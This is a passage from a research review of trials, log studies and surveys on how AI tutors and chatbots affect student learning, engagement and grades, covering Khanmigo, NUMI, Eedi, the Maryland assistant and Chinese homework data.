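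The unaided test at the end of the course showed no significant difference between the three groups. With only 55 students, the comparison was very unlikely to detect one. Many others had skipped the test because a printing mistake in the syllabus made them think it was optional. The low average for help on demand would need to be tested in a larger study before it could justify changing a course.

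Students who tried first were still influenced by the AI. About 39% of the deferred group made at least one revision that harmed their hint, and a few whose original hints had not given away the solution did so after seeing GPT-4's version. Both groups with AI also struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed, including some trivial ones.

The delay in this study ended when the student had written something. In the Berlin study it ended after ten minutes, whether the student was stuck or still reading. No experiment here compared the two kinds of delay directly, but only the first adapts to the student. Singh and colleagues found no sign that an attempt-based delay reduced learning.

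### Restricting help, leaving it open or teaching its use

Respecting a learner's choice requires deciding which choice counts, because her choices can conflict. A chess player may click for help during a game but say, when asked afterwards, that she prefers no tips. Anthropic's standard is the reliance a person would endorse on reflection, which favours her later answer, and the test scores suggest that this answer was right.

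Students can also be wrong, even on reflection, about when to use a tutor. Fischer and colleagues asked their students how long someone should read before using the tutor to get the best score. Those who had studied without the tutor said about 17 minutes, and those who had used it said about 15.5. The students with full access did best, and they had started using it after less than six minutes. A tutor that enforced the students' estimates would have made them wait even longer than the experiment did.

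The evidence for restricting help is strongest when the student would otherwise ask the tutor to do what she is practising. A suitable principle might be "During practice, show the answer only after the student has committed to one of her own." She still gets the answer, but later. Hamsa Bastani suggests other limits, such as a 30-second wait or a fixed number of requests per session. The chess trial tested neither, and the Berlin result is a reason not to assume that a delay is harmless.

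Letting the software decide when to help also requires it to be more capable. A chess engine can identify the positions that matter, but a language model has to judge from a student's working when to interrupt her. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) treats this as a decision the model must make repeatedly as it follows her reasoning. If the model gets the timing wrong, the student cannot correct it by asking for help.

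Compulsory support may also weaken students who were managing well without it. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week trial in which 121 high-school physics students had to use a system that recommended personalised material. Low achievers who received AI-generated hints improved by 0.67 SD. Among high achievers, self-regulated learning fell by 0.48 SD. The groups were small, and physics marks alone would not have shown this fall.

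Open access makes more sense when the student wants an explanation, particularly if she is an adult who can manage her own time. The principle could be "Explain whatever the student asks about, when she asks." This gives her the most freedom but also requires the most self-control.

Teaching students to use a tutor well does not restrict how they can use it. In Chile, students who ignored the emails could still ask for the full answer. A tutor could do the same by suggesting a way of working at the start of a session, explaining why, and accepting a refusal. But the students who most need the advice may be the least likely to take it.

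Students can also restrict themselves. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) reviews 75 studies of AI in education and counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Deming is now more hopeful than he was in January, but still thinks students need protection from the temptation to take the easy answer. His model is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

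Economic theory can explain why someone might want this. An extra option usually cannot make a person worse off, because she can ignore it. But in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model junior researchers for whom ignoring a tempting option takes effort. Suppose solving a problem alone is worth 10 to a student, and the effort of resisting the solution button reduces that value by 3. She ends up with 7 even if she never clicks, so she would be better off without the button. In some cases, however, AI in the model leads people to acquire more skill.

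A tutor could let a student decide at the start of a session whether full solutions will be available, then keep to that choice until the session ends. The software would have to store the choice as a locked setting, because a student who only typed it into the chat could cancel it in her next message. She should be able to choose differently the next day. None of these experiments tested such a setting, but 40% of the chess players wanted no tips, which suggests that some learners would use it.

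## Trials in ordinary classes

Most people in the experiments above had volunteered, and many were paid. In ordinary classes, the school or district chooses the tutor, and pupils can usually ignore it.

Trials in such classes mostly compare all the students who had access to the tutor with all those who didn't, whether or not they used it. If the tutor makes no difference to students who ignore it, then:

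effect of access = share of students who use it × average effect on those students

For example, if a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD but only one student in five uses it, the average effect across the class is only 0.06 SD. A school thinking of buying the tutor needs the class average, while a developer who wants to know whether the tutor teaches well needs the effect on users.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

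*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial that ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The trial tested Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and videos, together with its guided tutor, Khanmigo. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, after getting early access to GPT-4, and set it up to give hints and ask questions but not supply answers.

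The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where pupils could open Khanmigo with a click. The other grades continued their usual remedial maths, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without a conversational tutor.

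Tests, absences and cancelled sessions reduced practice to about 30 minutes a week. Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD over a school year on the district's maths test. The gain was close to zero in the first year and about 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, although the difference between the years could be due to chance.

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers to "anchor on" a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the second year's gain scaled up to a pupil who stayed in the remedial sessions all year. Pupils left the sessions when their maths improved, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of those who had gained most. The scaled-up figure would be too high if pupils who left kept benefiting from what they had learned.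 Like the smaller figures, it measures the effect of the whole programme, not of Khanmigo alone.

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't isolate the tutor's effect. Oreopoulos and Low compare their result with an earlier study of Khan Academy practice alone. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades spent an average of 10.8 hours on the site. At the earlier study's rates, that much practice would produce a gain of 0.05 SD in a typical class and 0.09 SD in the most efficient ones, so practice alone could account for the whole effect. But the earlier study also found that weaker pupils gained less per hour, so Khanmigo or the supervised sessions may also have contributed.

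The district's test also determined which exercises pupils received, so the practice may have prepared them unusually well for that test. Results from Tennessee's separate state test would help to check this, but they were not yet available when Oreopoulos and Low published the paper in August 2026.

### A tutor that follows its principles and is ignored

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to records of their exercises. Almost all of them (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly brief:

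| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or something similar | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that asks one small question at a time invites them.

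Most pupils rarely talked to Khanmigo, even though it had the rule that many schools would want. Tests with simulated students would not have revealed this problem, because simulated students always reply. Counting leaked answers would not have revealed it either, because a tutor can't leak answers to pupils who never open the chat.

A pupil who writes 3x − 4, sees that her answer is wrong and finds the mistake herself doesn't need to ask the tutor for help. The records don't show how many mistakes pupils could fix alone, so it would be wrong to say that the tutor failed 83% of the time. But these pupils were in remedial classes, where many mistakes probably needed explaining. They were free to decide when to ask for help, but learner autonomy also includes getting better at asking, and there is little sign that they were.

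The reason pupils asked so rarely is less clear. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many pupils tried to get answers out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. That explanation is plausible, but message counts can't establish the cause. Khan Academy's leaders have also said that students often struggled to put their questions into words. If refusals did drive pupils away, a Khanmigo that gave answers more readily would get more use, but the extra use might only be the kind of copying that did harm in the Turkish trial.

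On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that the chat opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. Pupils were no more likely than before to send a message after a mistake. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor. According to Barshay, it now gives pupils who haven't tried a problem little more than a hint and some encouragement, but it appears automatically after a wrong answer and works through the problem with them.

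Most of the written principles discussed earlier concern what a tutor should write once a student has sent a message. In Tennessee, who started the conversation and when mattered more. A system prompt can't control this if the software doesn't run the model until the student clicks. A school that writes principles for a tutor should therefore include one about when the tutor offers help, such as "After a second wrong answer, suggest a specific next step, and let the student decline."

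The trial can't rule out a small benefit from adding Khanmigo to Khan Academy, though Barshay concludes that it added nothing. If using the tutor after every mistake would produce a gain of 0.20 SD a year, and the benefit is proportional to use, a pupil who used it after 17% of her mistakes would gain 0.034 SD. The trial couldn't detect a gain that small, because its estimate for a school year is uncertain by about 0.07 SD either way.

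### Human helpers for an AI reading platform

One way to get pupils to use an AI tutor is to have a person sit with them. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested this in two US school districts with an AI platform that gave young children individual reading instruction and feedback. In one district, 174 children in grades 1 to 5 used it in an after-school programme, with staff as helpers. In the other, 181 children in grades 1 to 3 used it during school, with middle-school pupils who were good at English as helpers.

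All the children had access to the platform, and the researchers randomly chose who also got a helper. Each helper checked in with a group of two to five children, encouraged them, fixed technical problems and talked with them afterwards about how it had gone, but did not teach reading. This support left about 15 minutes of a 30-minute session for the platform, while children without a helper were supposed to use it for the full 30 minutes.

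Without a helper, 39% of the children in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform at all. Those with helpers used it more, even though their sessions left less time for it:

| | After-school programme | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Average use without a helper | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a helper | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
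| Increase in stories read | 71% | 80% |

The company behind the platform says children typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week. Over the whole trial, the helpers added about 22 minutes in the first district and 98 in the second. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

The trials provide almost no evidence on whether the platform can teach reading. Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026). A research brief described in SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that human oversight of AI tutors helps engagement but not achievement. These two trials only weakly support the conclusion about achievement, because the helpers never raised use to a level at which anyone expected a gain.

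### NUMI and the three-in-a-row rule

Another approach is to build the tutor into the exercise and give pupils a reason to use it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district. The researchers' platform, NUMI, has videos, exercises and a guided tutor beside each problem. Pupils used it for one maths lesson at the end of March 2026 and took a short test about a week later.

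When pupils logged in, the software randomly assigned each one to have the AI tutor or not. Those without it could read a worked solution after a mistake. The software also randomly assigned pupils to follow a mastery rule or not. Pupils under the rule had to watch at least a minute of the video and get three questions in a row right before moving on. The others could move on after attempting one question.

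Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the rule and the tutor to work well together. A pupil who uses the tutor only to get past one question still has to solve the next, so she has a reason to understand the explanation.

With the rule alone, pupils practised more but did not clearly do better on the later test. In the first exercise, they attempted 4.6 more questions and were 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. But they answered only 1.2 more questions correctly, so about three-quarters of the extra attempts were probably wrong. A pupil who doesn't know how to expand a bracket can repeat the same mistake many times when the software requires three correct answers.

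The tutor made pupils slower and more accurate. They completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on a question. After a mistake, they were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer. The improvement was larger under the mastery rule. The Hechinger Report notes that a pupil can skim a worked solution without finding out what she did wrong, whereas NUMI takes her through the steps one at a time.

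A week later, pupils given both the tutor and the rule scored about three percentage points higher on the question from the first exercise than pupils given only the rule. The two groups did not differ on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. We would expect this pattern if the tutor had helped pupils learn the topic.

But the gain is only marginally significant and comes from a single question in one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. It is also about as large as the benefit of practising the topic at all, which shows that one lesson has little effect. NUMI still provides better evidence about the AI than the Khanmigo trial, because both NUMI groups used the same platform and only one had the tutor.

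### A conversation after every mistake

In a larger successor to their supervised LearnLM trial, Eedi and Google DeepMind tested a tutor that starts a conversation after every mistake. If low engagement were the only problem, this tutor should raise test scores. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 students in ten UK secondary schools, who practised maths on Eedi's platform for one lesson a week from April to July 2026.

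Each student got one of four kinds of help throughout, chosen at random, whenever she answered a question wrong:

- the platform's standard written help
- a text chat with an expert human tutor
- a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a person approved
- a chat with an AI tutor that also received a summary of her past misconceptions and work habits

Students who got any kind of chat correctly answered between 56% and 58% of similar follow-up questions, compared with 43% for students who got the standard help. The AI did about as well as the human tutors, and the summaries of students' past work made little difference.

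After ten weeks, though, no chat group scored higher on Star Maths, a broad standardised test, than students with the standard help. Students with human tutors scored slightly lower than the other groups. The likely reason is that students who stopped to talk after each mistake covered fewer topics. NUMI slowed pupils down in a similar way.

The flat result does not rule out a lasting effect from the help, because a student can learn the topics she talked about and still score no better on a test that covers many others, especially after only about five hours of practice. But it suggests that getting students into a conversation is not enough to raise their general level in maths within a term, even when the tutor is an expert human.

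Missing scores weaken the comparison. Eedi's *Launched*, which announced the trial, reported 1,525 students, but only 916 took the test both before and after. There were also signs that tutoring helped girls slightly and held boys back. The researchers call this tentative, but suggest some boys may have felt singled out by a conversation after every mistake. In September, Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI talks to them directly and people step in only if something goes wrong.

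### Choosing the next exercise

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that varied the exercises students practised rather than how the tutor talked with them. The trial took place in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, from January to June 2025. Every student had lectures, exercises and the same guided tutor, which avoided giving answers until the student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed series of exercises from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each new exercise.

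Older software of this kind usually records only whether an answer is right. That works badly in programming, where almost everyone's first attempt fails, often because of a typing mistake. The Taipei system used more information:

1. It kept many possible descriptions of the student, each with a probability. A description included her starting level, the highest level she could reach in that part of the course and how fast she learned.
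2. After each exercise, a language model estimated how many serious attempts she had needed and how good her conversation with the tutor had been. Asking what a line of code meant counted as a better sign than asking for the answer.
3. The system gave more weight to the descriptions that fitted this evidence.
4. It simulated many possible series of exercises at four levels of difficulty, picked the series with the best predicted result and gave her the first exercise in it. Then it repeated the process.

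Students with the adaptive exercises scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam that they took in person without AI. Chung and colleagues equate this with up to six to nine months of schooling, but Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report, in *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026), that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The course lasted only five months, so the conversion is doubtful and the result in SD is more trustworthy.

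AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that beginners and students at less selective schools gained most. It attributes the gain almost entirely to engagement, since students given adaptive exercises spent more time, made more attempts and had better conversations with the tutor. Chung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they did not assign engagement at random, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain.

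The trial can't show whether the tutor helped, because both groups had it. It also took place under favourable conditions. Students were working towards a government-backed certificate that they could use in college applications. They had to solve each exercise before going on to the next, and the platform blocked copying and pasting. The analysis includes only 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, mainly because others dropped out or broke the rules. However, the two groups lost students at similar rates.

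The software also chose what students practised next, a decision that self-regulated learners make for themselves. A Python exam can show that the software's choices were better than a fixed list, but it would take a different test to show whether students became better or worse at choosing their own practice.

### The Maryland trial

The most worrying result comes from the University of Maryland, which wanted to test its AI study assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested it with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects ranging from maths and biology to English (2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*).

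The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. It ran on GPT-4o and searched course materials that the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch on a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of term. In most classes, the assistant was therefore closer to an open chatbot with course notes than to a guided tutor.

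Among sections of the same course, students with access did worse on every one of these measures:

| Measure | Effect of access |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Pages viewed on the course website | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the website | −0.51 SD |
| Recorded participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

The abstract published in October gives the grade result only for these matched sections. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades fell by 0.29 SD across all the courses. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence of lower grades is weaker in the full sample. Participation fell by similar amounts in both samples. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

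Students mostly asked the assistant for information, explanations or solutions (73.8% of requests). Another 11.3% of requests were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the students' own work. These figures alone do not establish that students used the assistant's answers in place of doing the coursework, or that they learned less.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, gives a strong reason to doubt this. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. Most use was in one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen, an education professor, would expect a tool that so few students used to have almost no effect, and he thinks such large effects lack face validity.

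A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only its users, and 15% of students in the matched sections used it, users' grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, and their participation by 6 SD. A chatbot is very unlikely to have effects this large, especially when many of its users opened it only once. Either access changed something for students who didn't use the assistant, or something else caused much of the difference.

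Access to an AI assistant could affect students who don't use it. Liu and colleagues point to the wider availability of AI at the university and in society. When an instructor announces an official assistant, students may conclude that AI is acceptable in the course and use ChatGPT instead. Instructors might also teach differently when they expect an assistant to answer questions. These hypotheses are reasonable, but records of the university's own assistant don't show what students did with other tools.

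Differences between instructors are another possible cause. A strict marker lowers the grades of a whole class, and with only 15 instructors in each group, random assignment may not balance such differences well. Recorded participation includes quizzes, assignment submissions and discussion posts, so it also depends on how many of these an instructor sets online. Final grades may likewise reflect homework and marking standards as well as what students can do alone.

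The trial is therefore weak evidence that an AI tutor lowers grades, but much better evidence that most students won't use an assistant just because it is added to a course website. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university was still holding back a wider release in October.

### Under-use and over-use

The trials tested different things, so their effects do not form a ranking of tutors:

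| Trial | What one group had | What the comparison group had | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, 2024–2026 | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial maths | Messages in 17% of sessions with a mistake (median pupil) | +0.06 to +0.08 SD over a school year |
| Reading platform, reported June 2026 | The platform and a human helper | The platform alone | About 3 and 10 minutes a week with a helper | No gain in reading |
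| NUMI, March 2026 | Exercises with an AI tutor | Exercises with worked solutions | One lesson | +3 points on one question, under the mastery rule |
| Eedi, April–July 2026 | AI or human chat after mistakes | Standard written help | One lesson a week | No gain on a broad maths test |
| Taipei, January–June 2025 | Guided tutor, adaptive exercises | Same tutor, fixed exercises | Five-month course | +0.15 SD |
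| Maryland, autumn 2025 | GPT-4o assistant | Same or similar courses without it | About 15% ever used it | Grades −0.37 SD in matched sections, −0.29 SD overall |

A tutor can fail because students use it too much or too little. Some hand it the work they need to practise, as many did with the open chatbot in Turkey. Others stay stuck or repeat a mistake that a hint would have fixed. Students who use the tutor too little don't become over-dependent on it, but they may still be no better at working alone by the end of the year.

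Average usage figures can hide both pupils who ignore the tutor and pupils who depend on it too much. Suppose 24 pupils in a class of 30 never open the tutor, and the other six each send it 25 messages to have it do their homework. The average of five messages per pupil looks healthy, but nobody is using the tutor well. A pupil can also do both, ignoring the school's guided tutor in class and copying from an open chatbot at home.

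Getting pupils to use a tutor more can also make superficial use more common. Barshay reports that Khan wants to give pupils credit for redoing a problem with Khanmigo's help after a mistake. This would probably increase use, but a pupil could earn the credit by clicking through the steps. NUMI's rule is harder to satisfy that way because the pupil still has to answer three questions in a row correctly.

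Schools can also make the tutor part of the lesson instead of letting pupils decide whether to use it. In Taipei, the exercises counted towards a certificate. Having teachers choose the exercises may also help, since half the pupils in an Arizona study of the maths tutor Goblins did at least two problems a week. But compulsory practice does not guarantee that pupils will have useful conversations with the tutor. Pupils in Tennessee used Khan Academy in a supervised daily session and still did most of the exercises without writing to its AI tutor, Khanmigo.

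A guided tutor may still work in an ordinary school. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), an eight-week trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools found that Gemini's Guided Learning mode raised maths scores by 0.26 SD, a bigger gain than in any of the school trials in the table. The students who were already strongest gained most.

Weaker students may also benefit less from a tutor because they use it less. In the reading trials, the children who used the platform without a helper tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. But at Maryland, students with the lowest high-school grades were generally the most likely to try the assistant, which in most of their classes would give them an answer straight away.

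## Usage logs, grade records and surveys

Most of what students do with AI happens outside any trial, on tools they picked themselves. Software logs and school records cover far more of these students than a trial could, often for years. But students decide whether to use AI, so users may differ from non-users in ways that no record shows.

Researchers usually compare AI users with non-users in one of two ways. They can match students with similar records, such as the same earlier test scores. Or they can use difference-in-differences, as Strömberg and colleagues did in China, and compare how much each group changed. Matching fails if students with the same scores differ in motivation. Difference-in-differences accounts for lasting differences of that kind, but not for an event that both leads a student to start using AI and lowers her marks.

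### What a chat log leaves out

A chat log records what the student typed, but a person or a language model has to classify each request, and the results depend heavily on the categories used. In the Maryland trial, 73.8% of requests fell into a group that combined information, explanations and solutions, so the figure mixes requests a teacher would welcome with ones that would worry her. Contractor and Reyes separated the two at Middlebury and found far more students asking for explanations than handing the work over to AI, but they had told students that the main task was to learn.

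Finer categories of request still don't show whether a student tried a problem before asking for help. The request "solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5" may come from a student who has got x = 9 twice and wants to find her mistake, or from one who hasn't started the problem.

Counting messages also gives more weight to students who send more of them. Suppose ten students each paste in one question and copy the answer, while an eleventh sends 30 messages asking for explanations. Three-quarters of the messages would ask for an explanation, even though ten of the eleven students copied.

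Chat logs from a university or an AI company cover only that organization's own tool, so they don't show what a student does with other tools. They also leave out students who use no AI, so chat logs alone can't show what users would have learned without AI.

### Faster work on a maths platform

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used logs from ALEKS, a maths practice platform, to compare how long students spent on problems before and after ChatGPT's release. Among college students, time on problems that a student could easily hand to a chatbot fell by 2.8% a quarter, which compounds to about 27% over eleven quarters.

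| Students | Total fall in study time on AI-susceptible problems |
|---|---|
| College | 26.9% |
| High school | 31.3% |
| Middle school | 9.0% |
| Grade 5 | None detectable |

The logs don't record whether anyone used AI, so its use can only be inferred from the pattern of changes. The age differences are consistent with AI use, because ten-year-olds are the least likely to use a chatbot by themselves. The best evidence is that the change disappeared when someone supervised the college students. If students had simply become quicker at maths, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

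Proctoring also stops a student from asking a chatbot for a good explanation, so this check alone can't show that all the time saved came from copying. A later test of what students remembered gives more evidence. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that Claude compiles and a statistics professor reviews, reports that the odds of a correct answer fell by a cumulative 25%. A student who would have had an 80% chance of answering correctly would instead have a 75% chance, as the odds would drop from 4:1 to 3:1. That is a much smaller loss than the Chinese study found.

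### Two problems a week in Arizona

Goblins is a maths practice site with an AI tutor that helps pupils by text, voice and shared whiteboard. Teachers choose the problems. During the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the research organisation that commissioned the study, equates this with about three extra months of learning.

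As Barshay points out, the pupils who used Goblins more may just have been more motivated. That alone could produce the whole result. Suppose the tutor teaches nothing, and diligent pupils go on to score 0.20 SD higher than other pupils with the same earlier marks. If 70% of the regular users are diligent but only 15% of the rest are, the regular users will score 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 SD higher on average. Matching pupils on past scores won't remove this gap, because diligence raises later scores even among pupils whose past scores are equal.

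Differences between teachers are a second possible explanation. Teachers decided who got which problems, and a teacher organised enough to set two a week may also teach better lessons. Teachers in the study were also encouraged to use Goblins with struggling pupils, who might have been expected to make less progress, and this could bias the result in the other direction.

The small amount of practice is another reason for doubt. The company estimates that two problems take about five minutes, so a pupil could reach 50 in roughly two hours. Pupils in the second year of the Khanmigo trial averaged 10.8 hours on Khan Academy and gained about 0.08 SD. Two hours of practice would have to be remarkably effective to account for 0.11 SD, although many Goblins users did more than the minimum and the two studies used different tests.

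The company's marketing includes none of these caveats. Goblins says that doing two problems a week has as much effect as replacing a mediocre teacher with the best one in the district, a difference it puts at about 0.24 SD. It also cites the study's "Tier 2" status, a US federal evidence rating that does not require random assignment. A head teacher who sees a figure like this should ask whether the users were chosen at random. Accelerate hopes to fund a randomised trial.

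The usage figures don't need this correction. Half the pupils reached two problems a week on Goblins, which is unusually good for educational software. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for such products.

### When good homework becomes a bad sign

The Chinese study of 26,811 students has much better data than the Arizona study because it follows each student's homework and exams over time, but it contains no conversations. Strömberg and colleagues inferred outsourcing from the time between opening and submitting each assignment, which the homework platform recorded. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes, so the researchers counted AI users who finished faster as outsourcing their homework. By this definition, 58% of AI users were outsourcing, rising to 81% among those who had used AI for more than five months.

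Among students without AI, those with better homework marks also did better in exams, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher marks went with lower exam scores. A teacher who used homework marks to decide who needed help would therefore have missed some of the students who were learning least.

The losses were uneven:

| Students | Fall in monthly exam scores, 6–10 months after starting AI |
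|---|---|
| Reported using AI for up to 1 hour a week | 5% |
| Reported using AI for 5 hours or more | 30% |
| Grades 7–9 | 24% |
| Grades 10–12 | 17% |
| Lowest third before AI | 16% |
| Highest third before AI | 24% |

The fall was largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%), followed by science and maths (about 22%), and smallest in Chinese (9%). Most trials of AI tutors have covered maths, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where students lose most.

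Losses rose steeply with hours of use, as one would expect if AI caused them, though waning interest in school could also produce this pattern. Perhaps the strongest students lost most because they had been getting the most out of their homework.

Students' exam scores fell by 20%, which is still puzzling because they saved only about two and a half hours of homework a week, or 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study, that these students were probably outsourcing other work too, and that skipping practice left them less able to follow the next lesson. All three explanations are reasonable, but the study didn't test them.

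Disruptions at home may also have lowered the scores. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a parent who leaves home to find work. The child might turn to AI for homework help and do worse at school because the parent is gone. Its author, Gabriel Demombynes, thinks such shocks played a very minor part, if any. He also notes that the 1.4 SD fall is more than four times the 0.31 SD gain in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

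In a survey that teachers sent through class chat groups, students reported when they had started using AI. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody checked that they did. If students had given dates that were too late, their decline should have begun before those dates, and the researchers found no sign of this. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower than it was but would not change its eventual size.

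A fall this large went unnoticed partly because few students used AI at first. The researchers estimate that it had therefore lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% by June 2024, and by 9.9% a year later. Each teacher also saw only one subject, where falls of 20% are not so rare. The decline took about six months, so students had little reason to connect it with their homework.

### Grades in Texas and Michigan

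*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined 507,076 course enrolments at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov had only final course grades, so the study could not have found a gap between homework and exam scores. Columbia's newsletter incorrectly reports that it found the same gap as the Chinese study.

He used a language model to list the tasks in the August 2022 syllabi of 319 courses, written three months before ChatGPT's release. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that involved writing or coding, then compared how grades changed in courses with more and less exposure.

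He estimates that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with neither. Writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, so the estimated effect there is about 3 points. The actual share of A grades rose from 44% in autumn 2022 to 48% in autumn 2025.

To test whether higher grades meant that students were learning more, Chirikov split the courses by how much take-home work counted towards the grade. If AI had made students better writers, they should have done better in supervised work too. For a course in which half the tasks involve writing or coding, his estimates imply that exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by about 9 percentage points if take-home work counted for more than 30% of the grade. If it counted for less, the rise was under 1 point and could be due to chance. Oral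 presentations, which AI can't give for the student, had no such link with grades.

This is good evidence that AI was doing some of the graded work, but it isn't evidence that students learned less than before, since a student could hand in a better essay and know as much as she would have otherwise. To detect a loss, Chirikov would have needed the same students' results on supervised tests.

A larger study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much less using records of 138,386 students at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured how much of each course's grade came from work done out of the instructor's sight, including essays, problem sets and take-home exams. They used GPT-5.1 to code the syllabuses and checked its results against 525 coded by hand.

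| | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Courses in the main analysis | 319 | 1,391 |
| Measure of exposure to AI | Share of tasks that are writing or coding | Share of the grade from unsupervised work |
| Syllabus used | August 2022 | 2019 |
| Effect on average grade (4-point scale) | +0.12 | No robust effect; more than 0.11 ruled out |

The pandemic makes these comparisons difficult. Teaching moved online in 2020, more of the assessment became unsupervised, and universities had not fully returned to normal when ChatGPT appeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of AI as:

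effect of AI = β₁ − λβ₂

Here β₁ is how much grades in more susceptible courses changed, relative to other courses, between the years before the pandemic and the years after ChatGPT's release. β₂ is the same relative change between the years before the pandemic and the pandemic itself, and λ is the share of β₂ that persisted. If β₁ is 0.04 and β₂ is −0.02, the effect of AI is 0.04 if none of the pandemic's effect persisted (λ = 0) and 0.06 if all of it did (λ = 1). Nobody knows the true λ, so the researchers drew a conclusion only when both of these extremes supported it. They drew none about grades, because one estimate was indistinguishable from zero and the other was small and positive.

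The two universities' results are closer when put on a common scale. The Michigan estimates are generally smaller than Chirikov's, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers disagree more about how to interpret the results. Chirikov thinks grades are losing their value as a signal of skill. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues reply that the change, less than half the step from B− to B, is too small to amount to such a loss yet, and that grades in susceptible courses still track students' pre-college test scores as well as they used to.

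Grades at Michigan may have stayed stable partly because instructors have been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic peak, a shift that began before ChatGPT's release. The study may also have missed some of the most affected courses, because its archive of syllabuses doesn't cover computer science, business or nursing.

### What students, teachers and parents say

Worry about AI is growing along with its use. According to Columbia University, surveys by the research organisation RAND found that the share of young Americans concerned about AI harming students' critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% in ten months, while the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62%. In an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American schoolteachers, 54% said that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking, though with a sample of that size the true share could easily be four points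 higher or lower. Strömberg and colleagues cite a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which more than 70% of parents and teachers worried that AI might weaken students' academic skills.

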